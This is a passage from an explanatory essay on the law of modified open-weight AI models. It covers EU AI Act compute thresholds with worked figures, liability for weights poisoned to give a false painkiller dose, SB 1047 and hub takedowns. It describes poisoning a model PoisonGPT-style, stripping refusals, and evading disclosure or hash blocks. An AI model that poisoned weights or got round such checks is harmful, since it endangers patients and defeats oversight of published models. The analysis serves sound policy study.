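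Whether contract and copyright claims would succeed depends on the unsettled questions about model licences and weights. Claims over copied text are simpler because a model card is ordinary writing, so a developer can claim copyright in it even if nobody can own the weights. A developer whose model page is cloned can therefore quickly send a takedown notice, unless the card's licence allows the copying.

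Computer-crime law fits the trojan in Mir2k's files well, because whoever wrote the trojan evidently meant to run it on other people's computers. The law is a poor fit for weights altered to give a false drug dose, since the model runs as its user asked and a wrong answer would be hard to treat as damage to a computer.

A patient hurt by the wrong dose could sue the publisher for negligence, but would have to show that the publisher owed them a duty of care and that the model caused the injury. The hospital could sue for fraud if the publisher knowingly misled it. Open licences usually disclaim liability, though a disclaimer normally won't protect a publisher who lied. The publisher may also be an anonymous account in another country, which would make either suit harder to bring.

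### The European Union's threshold for modifiers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is normally its developer. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. The main test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Suppose the base model has 30 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

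6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 6 × 10²³.

Tarnwick, the imaginary insurance software company, continues training the model on insurance documents, using three times the compute of the original training, or 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is nine times the threshold, so Tarnwick becomes a provider even if the model only gets better at reading claim forms.

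An anonymous account uses a calculation like PoisonGPT's to put the false painkiller dose into the same base model. Even if this meant running 100 million tokens through the model, at two operations per parameter per token, it would take

2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so the account doesn't become a provider under this test, however many patients the edit could harm. Removing the model's refusals by editing its weights would also fall far below the threshold.

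The Commission chose compute because it is a rough sign of how much a model's abilities have changed, and because those who modify models can estimate it. The threshold wasn't meant to detect tampering, and the Commission calls it indicative, but it is a poor guide to whether users need to know about a change.

The EU AI Act can help reveal hidden base models. A modifier who becomes a provider has to publish a summary of the training content, and the Commission's template asks for the name of any general-purpose model that was modified. A free and open-source licence doesn't remove this duty. If Cursor used about three times the compute that went into its Kimi base, as its vice president's figure implies, Composer 2 would be well over the threshold for making Cursor a provider. A company that used a tenth as much compute as the original developer could keep its base out of any such summary.

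### Proposals on safety removal and disclosure

No law in force in the United States or the European Union appears to ban a model merely because someone has removed its safety training, or to require every publisher to name the base model. The Trump administration's idea of requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models would cover an undisclosed Kimi base but not an undisclosed Llama base, which is American.

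California came close to regulating derivatives in 2024, but the governor vetoed the bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications", and to take reasonable care that derivatives made with little compute didn't cause catastrophic harm. Unlike the EU threshold, this would have made the original developer responsible for edits made with little compute. Critics had objected that a developer can't control what strangers do with published weights, which is a serious problem for any rule of this kind.

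Legislators can also regulate what a model is made to do. A British bill introduced in 2025 included an offence of supplying AI tools made or adapted to create sexual images of children. An honest label is no defence under such a rule. This approach is harder to extend to general-purpose models. According to WXXI News, the International AI Safety Report suggests that hubs restrict models trained specifically for harmful purposes, but warns that legitimate and malicious uses can be hard to tell apart once the weights are public.

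Removing a model from one hub may also achieve little. After the image-model site Civitai deleted some models, 404 Media found that archivists had put copies on Hugging Face and built a separate site where people could find them by entering the deleted file's SHA-256 hash. A hub could use the same hash to block exact copies, but changing a single bit of the file would get around the block.
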